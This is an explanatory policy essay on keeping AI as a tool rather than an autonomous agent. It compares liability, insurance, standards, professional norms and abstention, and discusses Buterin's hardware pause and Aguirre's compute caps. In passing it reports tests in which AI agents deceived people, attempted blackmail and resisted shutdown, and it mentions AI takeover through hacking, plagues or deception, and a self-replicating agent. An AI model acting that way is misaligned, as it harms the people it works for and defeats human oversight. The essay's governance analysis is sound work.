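# Keeping AI as a Tool Without a Central Ban: Liability, Insurance, Standards, Professional Norms and Abstention

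## The tool-only norm and five ways to uphold it without a ban

The tool-only norm is the rule that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should build tools rather than highly autonomous agents. A tool here is an AI system that acts only as a person directs, either step by step or within a narrow task, and pursues no goals of its own. An agent plans and acts over many steps with little human input. A government could write the rule into law, but custom or pressure could also uphold it, such as courts awarding damages, insurers refusing cover, or colleagues disapproving.

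Some supporters of the tool-only norm don't want a central authority to enforce it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls for AI tools in place of highly autonomous agents as part of defensive accelerationism (d/acc), his programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power. In *d/acc* (2025) he adds that the programme must not give more power to central authorities. An agency that decided who may build agents would be such an authority.

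### One invoice, paid two ways

Suppose a small furniture maker owes its timber supplier $4,800. If the bookkeeper uses AI as a tool, she initiates every step of the payment. She opens the invoice and asks the software to pull out the amount, the due date and the account number. The software returns them and notes that the account number differs from last month's. She phones the supplier, learns that a fraudster sent the new number, and types the right one into the bank's website.

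With an agent, she writes one instruction at the start of the month: "Pay whatever we owe our suppliers." The agent searches the mailbox, matches invoices to purchase orders, writes to a supplier about a missing reference, picks a payment date, logs in to the bank and sends the money. It may well catch the altered account number, perhaps more reliably than a tired bookkeeper would. If it doesn't, the $4,800 is gone before anyone has checked the payment.

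Many arrangements lie between these two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role the user keeps. The paper's worked example is a request for an economic report. The levels look like this when applied to the invoice.

| Level | The user's role | How the supplier gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper runs the work; the software helps when she asks, or offers suggestions that she can ignore |
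| 2 | Collaborator | She and the software divide the steps between them, and she can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The software plans and carries out the payment run and asks for her views; she can request changes but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The software stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The software does everything; she can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

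The same model, with the same access to the mailbox and the bank, could run at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can therefore keep a very capable model as a tool by making it consult its user before each action. But this separation also makes the norm easy to break. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of the program's course the model controls and gives sample code for each grade. In that code, adding one loop that runs until the model ends it turns a system that makes a single call to an outside function into a multi-step agent. A customer who can program could add such a loop to a model that its developer sold as a tool.

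Any tool-only norm needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems, and people draw it in different places. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, counts a system as autonomous if, among other things, it can act without a person's approval at each step. Mitchell and colleagues object only to the most autonomous systems, which can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, and they consider semi-autonomous systems a better trade-off between risk and benefit. An invoice agent that uses only the banking functions its developer supplied would be acceptable to Mitchell and colleagues but autonomous under ASTELD's definition. The word "agent" doesn't settle where the line goes either, because one of the scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves it for fully autonomous AI while noting that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

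Approval at each step is also an imperfect test. Feng and colleagues worry that users will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon passes the test while directing very little of the work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, which makes such cases hard to settle, both for insurers and for anyone enforcing a norm.

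### Why some people want the norm

One fear is that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people they work for. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) cite tests in which agents built on large language models deceived people, attempted blackmail and resisted shutdown, and they expect the danger to grow as the models improve. A tool with the same flaws would produce a bad answer, which a person might still reject. The other fear is that people will gradually lose control even if the systems work properly. A firm saves some time with each decision it hands over, until nobody there knows why one supplier gets paid before another. For society as a whole, Buterin writes of "irreversible human disempowerment". Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control a user cedes, the greater the risk to people. They base this on a review of products and earlier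 research, sorted by the values at stake, and do not count how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm.

### How common agents are

At the end of 2026, the tool-only norm would have to reverse an existing practice. ITWeb's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (2026) cites a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, which found that about 90% of professional software developers used AI coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July. Outside programming, the practice is more recent. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), published in August, reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said that they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

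Most of this work still seems to have a person close by. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines how business customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, spread their AI use over the week. Agents running around the clock would flatten the weekend dip, but Sunday's share of use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of card transactions. This is indirect evidence from one company's customers, and an agent that someone starts on a workday can still take many steps by itself. It does suggest that few firms have reached level 5. Some firms have even grown warier. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among firms deploying autonomous agents, the share that let them change live software after only automated checks, or plan to within a year,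 fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large change in one month may partly reflect who answered.

### Control before the act and after it

A government can deal with a risky product before anyone uses it or after it has hurt someone. Beforehand, it can ban the activity or require a licence, as for driving a car or selling a medicine. If it relies on damages instead, anyone may go ahead, and a court later makes whoever is responsible pay for the harm.

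Two American banks faced the same choice on a small scale in 2026. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, while Wells Fargo introduced terms, effective 24 November, that make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. JPMorgan's rule would stop the bookkeeper's agent from logging in. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the agent could pay the fraudster, and the furniture maker would bear the loss.

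Control before the act can prevent a harm too large for anyone to pay for, but it requires an authority to judge a product while evidence is thin and gives that authority the power to refuse it. Damages leave the judgement with the developer, who usually knows the product best, but they work only if a court can trace the harm to someone with the money to pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it could not pay what a court might award. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $1 million a year is well worth having. But a developer with $200 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

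The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects the incentive to build tools rather than agents. Under negligence, developers pay only for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. If the developer in the $4,800 example had tested its agent against altered account numbers as thoroughly as a careful firm would, and the agent still missed this one, the developer would owe the $4,800 under strict liability but nothing under negligence. If agents go wrong more often than tools even with reasonable care, strict liability makes their developers pay for the additional harm, which gives them a reason to build tools instead. Negligence gives them that reason only if a court finds that it was careless to build an agent where a tool would have done.

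### Five routes

Liability is the most straightforward way to uphold the norm without a ban. Whoever is responsible for an AI system pays for the damage it does, and the prospect of paying changes what people build and buy. The law can hold the user, the deployer (the firm that offers the AI as a service) or the developer liable. Buterin would start with users, because he thinks people who must answer for a system's actions will want one that follows their intentions closely.

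Insurance requirements build on liability. When a statute or a large customer requires developers to carry insurance, insurers influence what developers do through prices, policy conditions, inspections and refusals to insure. This is called regulation by insurance. Compulsory insurance also covers damages that a firm can't pay itself, up to the limit of the policy. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers base premiums directly on a system's agency, so that a high-agency system in a sensitive field costs more to insure unless its developer adds safeguards. They would measure agency from a model's internal activity along three dimensions: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing.

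A standard is a written description of a well-made product or a careful firm, and usually someone checks whether it is met. Feng and colleagues propose a standard for autonomy. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body and make the case, for example, that the agent works at level 3 and no higher. The body, which might be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would test the claim and issue an "autonomy certificate". The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new capabilities or a new setting. The law need not require certificates. Standards gain force when buyers ask for them, when courts use them as the measure of reasonable care, or when a legislature attaches a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets the standard.

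Professional norms depend on reputation. Scientists or engineers agree that certain work is off limits, and anyone who does it anyway risks trouble with colleagues, journals, funders and employers. Biologists have more practice at this than computer scientists. As early as the 1970s, they held off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face in effect proposed such a norm for their own field when they argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

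Abstention is a developer's decision not to build or release something it could. It needs no court, insurer or examiner, and the developer is equally free to reverse it. Competition is the obvious threat. Buterin, writing about attempts to slow technology in general, thinks restraint cannot last forever in a free world, because whoever finds deniable ways to continue will get ahead, though he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

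### Two questions for every case

A route can achieve its own aims without supporting the tool-only norm. The first question is therefore whether it pushes developers towards tools or only towards safer or insured agents. If an insurer covers payment agents on condition that a person confirms every change of account number, the furniture maker gets a better agent and keeps it. The firm would go back to a tool only if the premium made the agent cost more than the bookkeeper's time. Boddy and Joseph's precedent for insurance, the American car insurers' push for airbags, similarly made cars safer without giving anyone a reason to drive less.

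The other question is whether the route needs a gatekeeper whose refusal has the same effect as a refused licence. Any requirement can be a de facto licence if the activity cannot in practice go ahead without it. An autonomy certificate is voluntary on paper, but if every bank turned away uncertified agents, a developer that failed to get the certificate would be shut out of the payments business. The same holds where the law makes insurance compulsory and only one or two insurers will write the policy. For a supporter of d/acc that is a serious drawback, because the point of avoiding a licensing agency was to keep such power out of a few hands. How serious it is depends largely on whether a developer turned away by one examiner or insurer can go to another.

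## Buterin's proposal: tools, liability and an emergency hardware pause

Buterin set out defensive accelerationism in two essays, thirteen months apart. He wrote the first, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm. He pointed out that even the two world wars look small on a chart of life expectancy beside a century of gains from food, sanitation and medicine, so delaying technology by a decade is very harmful. But he thought the direction of technology mattered as well as its speed, because some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others, and he didn't expect people pursuing profit to pick those out.

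The "d" in d/acc stands mainly for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies ahead of others. Buterin wants technology that would keep people safe even if the wrong people were in charge. In the second essay, *d/acc*, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus from a single breath, and anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine. Air filters already slow the spread, and once 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they are infected, the outbreak dies away within two months. The AI in this story is an assistant that runs on a person's own device, reads the air data and recommends the safest restaurants.

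Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. He expects a world where attack is easy to be in constant danger of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes charge and never gives up power.

Buterin proposes a path for AI in three stages, starting with the tool-only norm. In the second, virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and myoelectrics (devices that read the electrical signals of muscles) should shorten the loop between what a person intends and what the machine does. In the third, superintelligence would be a tight coupling of people and machines. The norm is therefore temporary and sets no permanent limit on how capable AI may become. Whether people would still be in charge in the final stage is less clear, because if the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person might do little more than rubber-stamp its proposals.

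### Why not a regulator?

A government could impose the first stage by law. Buterin is wary of that, partly because of Covid. His concern is that an authority strong enough to contain a danger can also cause one, or make factual mistakes that affect everyone. Several governments had funded gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and he thinks this research may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing set off a political backlash. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so his first example is weaker than the others, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

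His followers seem to share the distrust. In 2023 Buterin asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. The respondents were not a random sample, and Buterin worried that they were underestimating the harm of delay.

Militaries are another difficulty. Buterin thinks that if a superintelligence causes a disaster, a military will most likely be responsible, but governments by default exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules.

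He also objects that legislators write rules for the conditions of their time. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to modified versions of existing models if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release and could have been liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because even Llama 3, Meta's large open model of that year, was probably under the threshold.

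By January 2025 Buterin saw a bigger flaw in the bill, which was its reliance on training cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, which was close to the best available, for about $6 million, or roughly a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. With OpenAI's o1, more of the cost came from running the model than from training it. Training cost is also a poor guide to autonomy, and the bill would have placed the same duties on a model's developer whether customers ran it as a tool or as an agent.

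### Who would pay

People who agreed on little else liked *My techno-optimism*. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, noted that both Andreessen and an account that warns about AI killing everyone had shared it approvingly. One reason may be that its proposals required so little of anyone. People who worked on AI safety told Buterin that if strong AI was only three years away, speeding up good technology would not be enough. Somebody would also have to slow down bad technology, which meant "powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset". Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay and admitted that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In *d/acc* he therefore asked what rules he would support if the risk was high and strong AI might be five years away.

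He begins with liability because courts can apply it to technology that legislators didn't foresee. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what to do with a model and its developer often can't foresee their choices. He expects liable users to want AI that keeps responding to their intentions, and calls such systems "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant science fiction robots that people drive from inside. He fears the alternative, a self-sustaining intelligence that no longer needs a human operator. AI that follows its user's intentions might still do something catastrophic, but only if the user wanted that.

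Whether user liability has this effect depends on how often agents go wrong. Suppose the furniture maker gets one fraudulent change of account number a year, on an invoice of $4,800. With a tool, the bookkeeper catches nine frauds in ten, so the firm can expect to lose $480 a year. If an agent catches 95 in 100, the expected loss falls to $240 and the firm also saves some of her time, so user liability gives it a reason to buy the agent. If the agent catches only eight in ten, the expected loss is $960, which is $480 more than with the tool, but the firm will still prefer the agent if it saves more than $480 worth of her time. For everyday errors, user liability therefore favors a tool only when the tool does better on reliability and savings combined. Buterin's argument is more convincing for an AI that goes rogue, since no saving on bookkeeping would make up for that.

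One objection to holding users liable is that they can't pay for a catastrophe, and some are poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that reassure customers about their risk. He accepts that the objection still has some force, and says that someone with money must have a reason to take care. His reply is plausible for losses that a large company could pay. But developers could reassure customers by testing an agent better or promising to cover their losses, and neither would turn the agent into a tool.

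That leads him to deployers and developers, who have the money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is. People often object that liability for them can't work with open models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them without a deployer. Buterin answers that the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that if they are open, deployer liability will do little good or harm. So far his guess has held up in at least one field, hacking. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a hacking benchmark. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026), it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models.

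Buterin does not want developers to carry all the liability. A developer who must pay for whatever its users do has reason to close its models, check users' identities, monitor what they do and block whole countries. He puts liability as close to the user as he can, partly to avoid this.

Buterin's general principle for the rest is a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use part of it, 20% in his illustration, for purposes the law sets. For example, a company that runs an AI service and can watch and stop its agents might have to use that power to block fraud. The principle fits d/acc well because it puts a burden on holding power, but it fits the tool-only norm less well. A developer could escape the tax by publishing its model's weights, and a stranger could then add the loop that turns the model into an agent.

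Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If an agent broke into a hospital's servers and used them to attack a power grid, the hospital would be liable for part of the damage. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to secure their systems before any AI attacked them, and they are more likely than individual users to have the money to pay damages. Buterin considers the idea very friendly to d/acc, because it would lead to spending on defence all over the world without giving any authority more power.

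Equipment liability is also hard on the hospital, which is itself a victim. Buterin doesn't specify whether an owner who had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay, and this matters more now than when he wrote. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*, reports a speech in which Buterin argued that AI had overturned old security assumptions, such as that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws. If AI systems can find flaws that nobody knew about, a careful owner may still get hacked. Under negligence, such an owner would often owe nothing, which would weaken the incentive to improve security. Strict liability would keep the incentive but punish owners who could have done nothing more. Neither rule would encourage anyone to build a tool instead of an agent, because the people who pay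 are not the people who build the AI.

### The pause button

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as "a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency". He expects such a cut to matter because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power over several generations.

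Buterin mentions simpler versions, such as making owners register AI hardware and prove where it is, but he describes a cryptographic version in most detail. Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. Once a week the chip would look for digital signatures, codes that only their owner can produce but anyone can check, from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any signature was missing, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would serve every machine in the world, so in practice nobody could keep one machine running without keeping all the others running too. The bodies could also have to prove that they had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls.

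Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is one reason Buterin aims for 90–99% rather than 100%. He also expects people to resist any attempt to put the lock in laptops, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance.

Giving three bodies the power to switch off most of the world's AI looks much like the central control that d/acc is supposed to avoid. Because all three must sign, any one of them could stop every data centre that runs on the locked hardware by not signing for a week, or threaten to do so to get its way on another issue. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove this veto, but two bodies could then keep the machines running while the third warned of danger.

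Buterin replies that the switch can't single anyone out, and that any limit on computing power should apply to everyone equally. A government that ordered a shutdown by law could exempt its army, and one exemption would lead to others. A lock that works the same way on all hardware makes exemptions difficult, and inspectors could check at random that it was in place. He contrasts this with export controls, which rest on trusting one's own side and not the other, and with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

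Buterin's reply deals with favouritism but not with a mistaken or malicious shutdown. The three bodies could not approve one company and refuse another, as they could with licences, but they would still have the power to shut everyone down, and d/acc was meant to spread power out. Military use would also be hard to control, because a country that makes its own chips could leave the lock off the ones it gives its army, and military sites are the hardest places for an outsider to inspect.

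The hardware pause also doesn't distinguish tools from agents. Triggering it would stop a bookkeeper's invoice reader along with an agent that pays invoices by itself. The pause is meant to give people time, and it gives developers no particular reason to build tools rather than agents.

Buterin was still recommending the button almost a year later. In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2025) reports that Buterin would rather build the capacity for an emergency cut of 90–99% than slow AI down immediately. He also wanted rules to distinguish huge data centres from small or decentralised systems.

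In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that both liability and the hardware pause have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. The pause would not cover laptops. He wants to use the time to build defences against the ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or deceiving people. Liability also gives people all over the world a reason to adopt these defences, and he mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage defence against deception. He has also spent his own money on secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, $40 million according to iProUP.

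### The Automaton and the brake

In February 2026 a developer openly broke the tool-only norm, giving Buterin a chance to defend it. CryptoRank reports that on 17 February the developer, Sigil Wen, claimed on X to be the first person to build an AI, called the Automaton, that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes the plan behind it, in which AI agents would hold assets, trade, and pay for their own computing power from their earnings, without human approval. These are the developer's claims, and they don't show that the Automaton could sustain itself.

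"Bro, this is wrong," Buterin replied two days later, objecting that Wen was lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports the rest of his argument. He thought such an agent would, for now, produce "slop instead of solving useful problems for people". Once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, a longer distance would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for humanity. He added that the point of Ethereum was to set people free, not to create something that goes off on its own while people's lives stay the same or get worse.

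Buterin's objection is about "feedback distance." He had already argued in 2025 that systems which allow more human input give better and safer results, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*. The bookkeeper corrects her software every few minutes, but if the Automaton worked as Wen described, nobody would need to correct it.

Wen's agent would also be hard to fit into Buterin's liability scheme. User liability works because somebody decides what the AI does and can be sued for it, but an agent that earns the money to run itself has no user in the ordinary sense. Though Buterin himself could only express disapproval, a court could still pursue Wen as the developer, or whoever rented the agent its computing power, if it could find them and they had money to pay damages.

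Buterin's most recent statements are mixed on whether anyone should try to slow AI down. In October 2026 Moonshot AI deliberately left advanced hacking material out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model, and Buterin supported the decision. According to iProUP, he said the world needed as much time as possible to check old code and prove new code correct before the strongest cyberattacks arrived. He considered restricting what a model can do much less harmful than restricting who may use it, which he feared would lead to identity checks, surveillance and a society in which nationality and credentials decide who gets the good models.

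The speech that Faridi reports was the keynote at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in Mumbai on 3 November. On the same day, Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in German that Buterin regarded a brake on AI as *aussichtslos* (hopeless), which is Dobler's summary rather than a quotation. The word fits Buterin's view that restraint on technology cannot last forever, but it fits less well with his praise for Moonshot about three weeks earlier or with a pause button designed to gain a year or two. He most likely doubts that a brake could hold permanently but still wants whatever time people can get.

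### Nothing to stop a developer who says no

Buterin returned to the subject in writing on 28 November, warning that he had only "medium confidence in all of this". *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) answers *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which the essayist Scott Alexander had published four weeks earlier. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that people who think AI companies are building something that could end the world should leave them and say why in public. Alexander's first choice would be a worldwide pause. Failing that, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be in the lead, so that they can stop together just short of superintelligence, use their lead to make it safe, and release it before less careful rivals catch up. He objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

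Buterin replies that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as a cruder one in which America simply races to dominate. In both, people who believe they are the good guys speed up the thing they fear. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further argument that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would see the others' speed as a threat, and the careful companies would end up racing one another. Buterin would rather spread defensive AI widely, so that nobody gets a decisive lead. He also suggests keeping parts of a model's weights in different countries to make it harder for one organisation to control the whole model. For people inside the laboratories, he offers SURA as one option and mentions quieter ones, such as moving to purely beneficial work.

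Alexander was writing about people who quit, but his complaint also applies to much of d/acc. A developer who wants to build agents can ignore an essay, a resignation or a rival's decision to leave something out of its training data. Spreading defences would make that developer's agents less dangerous but would not stop their development. Only liability and the hardware lock could make an unwilling developer change course, and both need governments. Courts have to be able to find the developer and collect damages, and the countries that make the chips have to agree on the lock and let inspectors check their military sites.

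## Aguirre's proposal: tool AI secured by compute caps as well as liability

Anthony Aguirre starts from the view, which Buterin reaches reluctantly, that developers who want to build autonomous AI won't stop unless governments make them. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay giving his own views rather than the institute's, Aguirre (2025) argues that companies and countries are in a race that none of them can easily leave on its own. Like Buterin, he wants AI to remain a tool, but he would supplement liability with a permanent ceiling on computing power and a licensing agency.

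### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre uses it to mean autonomous general intelligence because he thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
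- Strong generality means a wide range of tasks, including some that the developer never trained it for, and an ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best, which for a general model means a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was general but neither autonomous nor at expert level. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts but does nothing else.

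People have all three properties, so a machine that combined them could replace people instead of helping them. It would also be hard to control. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre called autonomy and control "almost antithetical", since autonomy means acting without the human input that control requires. A chatbot must return to its user for instructions, which keeps it at the user's speed. An autonomous system could run at 50 times that speed.

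Aguirre counts an AI system as a tool if it avoids this combination and stays under human control. His examples include coding assistants, research tools and even "competent but narrow and controllable agents". This is looser than the tool-only norm, because an agent that only paid suppliers could qualify. He asks that people stay closely involved and make the important decisions. If a system does act alone, its developer must estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the estimate. He hopes that mathematical proofs will one day provide such guarantees, though so far they work only for short programs and simple properties.

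Aguirre admits that the combination is hard to avoid, because improving one property tends to improve the others, and a very general, very capable model may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training models that plan poorly or only answer questions. He also accepts that cures for diseases would take longer with tools alone.

### The four measures

Aguirre's first measure is compute accounting. Developers would report how much computation they use to train and run their models, counted in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Reporting would start at 10²⁵ FLOP for training, about what the GPT-4 generation took, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for running a model. A developer that trained a small model on a larger one's output would have to count the larger model's training compute too.

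The second is a pair of hard caps. One would limit the total computation behind any model output to 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used by March 2025. The other would limit the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's rough estimate, OpenAI's o3 model would have needed about that speed to solve difficult puzzles as fast as a person. The speed cap would have allowed a machine that reasoned at about human speed on such problems, but not one 50 times faster.

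Chips would help enforce the caps. Any cluster able to run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor". In 2025, a cluster that fast took about 100 of Nvidia's newest chips and cost about $5 million. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips, though several parties could share the role. It could refuse a single customer, unlike the bodies behind Buterin's hardware pause.

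Aguirre's third measure is liability, and his fourth is a set of safety standards that get stricter the more of the three properties a system is strong in. A system strong in one would need little or no approval. If a system were strong in two, its developer would have to register it before training and have independent auditors test it before release. If it were strong in all three, the developer would need a national authority's approval before training, and the system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre would prohibit training or releasing any system above the compute caps until governments agreed to raise them.

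Three of the four measures need a central authority from the start. One agency would collect the compute reports, and another, probably new, would license the most capable systems. The caps would begin with an American executive order and pass to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Aguirre wants liability early because at first it needs only legislatures and courts. He doubts there is time for a process as long as that of the European Union's AI Act, which took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force.

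### Liability that rises with autonomy

Legislatures would declare it "abnormally dangerous" to build or run a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Aguirre would make liability for such AI strict, as it already is for people who transport explosives or petrol. It would fall on the companies that create and host the system, not on its end users, whom Buterin would hold liable first. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. Aguirre prefers this to ordinary fault-based liability because victims would struggle to prove who was at fault when so many firms contribute to an AI system and so few people understand how it works.

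Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre's reason is that lawsuits take years and usually end in fines that barely affect giant companies. A judge could also order a company to halt training or operation that endangered the public.

Any of five safe harbours would return a developer to ordinary negligence.

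- The system uses little computation, at most a tenth of either cap.
- It is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited scope for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, which means that it can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".
- Its developer can prove that it is safe and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

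For the first, credible figures would be enough. For the others, the developer would write a safety case (an argument backed by evidence), which an agency or an agency-accredited auditor would have to approve.

### One model, two products

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is half the training cap but over the limit for the compute safe harbour. The model matches human experts in accounting and many other fields. The developer sells it as an invoice reader, which extracts amounts and flags altered account numbers but can't send or pay anything. It also sells the same model as an office agent, which can use a customer's mailbox, browser and bank account to do whatever the customer asks.

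If a gang sent altered account numbers to 10,000 customers and each lost $4,800, the losses would total $48 million. The developer's liability would depend on which product the customers had bought.

| | Invoice reader | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Narrow or passive, if the auditor agrees | None, unless the developer can prove that it is safe |
| What victims must show | That the developer was careless | That the agent caused the loss |
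| If the developer tested with reasonable care | It owes nothing | It owes $48 million |
| If the hosting company goes bankrupt | The developer still pays only for its own carelessness | The developer may have to pay the whole sum |
| Executives | Ordinary law applies | Personally liable if grossly negligent |

If such a fraud has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, strict liability costs the developer an average of $480,000 a year, or $48 per customer. The developer can add that to the price, and customers will pay it if the extra time the agent saves them is worth more. For everyday losses, strict liability therefore mostly gives developers a reason to make safer agents. It pushes them towards tools only when the possible harm is too large or too hard to estimate to include in the price.

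Aguirre hopes that companies will not develop full AGI until they can make it safe, because "their own leadership are the parties at risk". But his conditions for personal liability weaken this deterrent. An executive who had ordered every reasonable test would risk only the company's money, unless a court decided that building such a system was itself grossly negligent.

The invoice reader's safe harbour isn't certain either. The developer trained the model for general use, so an auditor might not accept that it is narrow. It also isn't clearly passive if a customer could add the loop that turns a model into an agent. The developer's case is strongest if customers can reach the model only through the invoice screen. If the developer published the weights, it would probably lose the safe harbour. Aguirre accepts this result, and wants no exemption for open models because people will remove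 whatever safeguards they can. Buterin would see the pressure to close models as a serious drawback.

### Why liability would not stop the race

Aguirre writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" from a new technology. One reason is that a system that replaced even a fraction of workers could earn its owner trillions, because labour costs make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Compared with that, even a large award of damages might look like an ordinary business expense. Governments are also racing to build AGI, since some military leaders expect it to matter as much as nuclear weapons, and a threat of damages would do little to deter them. Damages would come too late if people had already lost control of AI.

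In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre said that agreed standards should be the main safeguard and that liability should cover what they miss. He includes compute caps because some people will still want to build a superintelligence that they expect to control. Inspectors can measure computation, and governments can write a numerical limit into a treaty without arguing over what "autonomous" means.

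A fixed cap would become outdated, however. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a result that needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the full cap, in March 2025 would need only 1.6 × 10²⁶ two years later, and the cap would no longer prevent it. He concedes that a cap "would not be a useful one for very long" at that rate. The international agency could lower it, but hardware is also getting faster, so the rules would have to cover ever smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. The caps would then affect many more people than the few large companies he has in mind.

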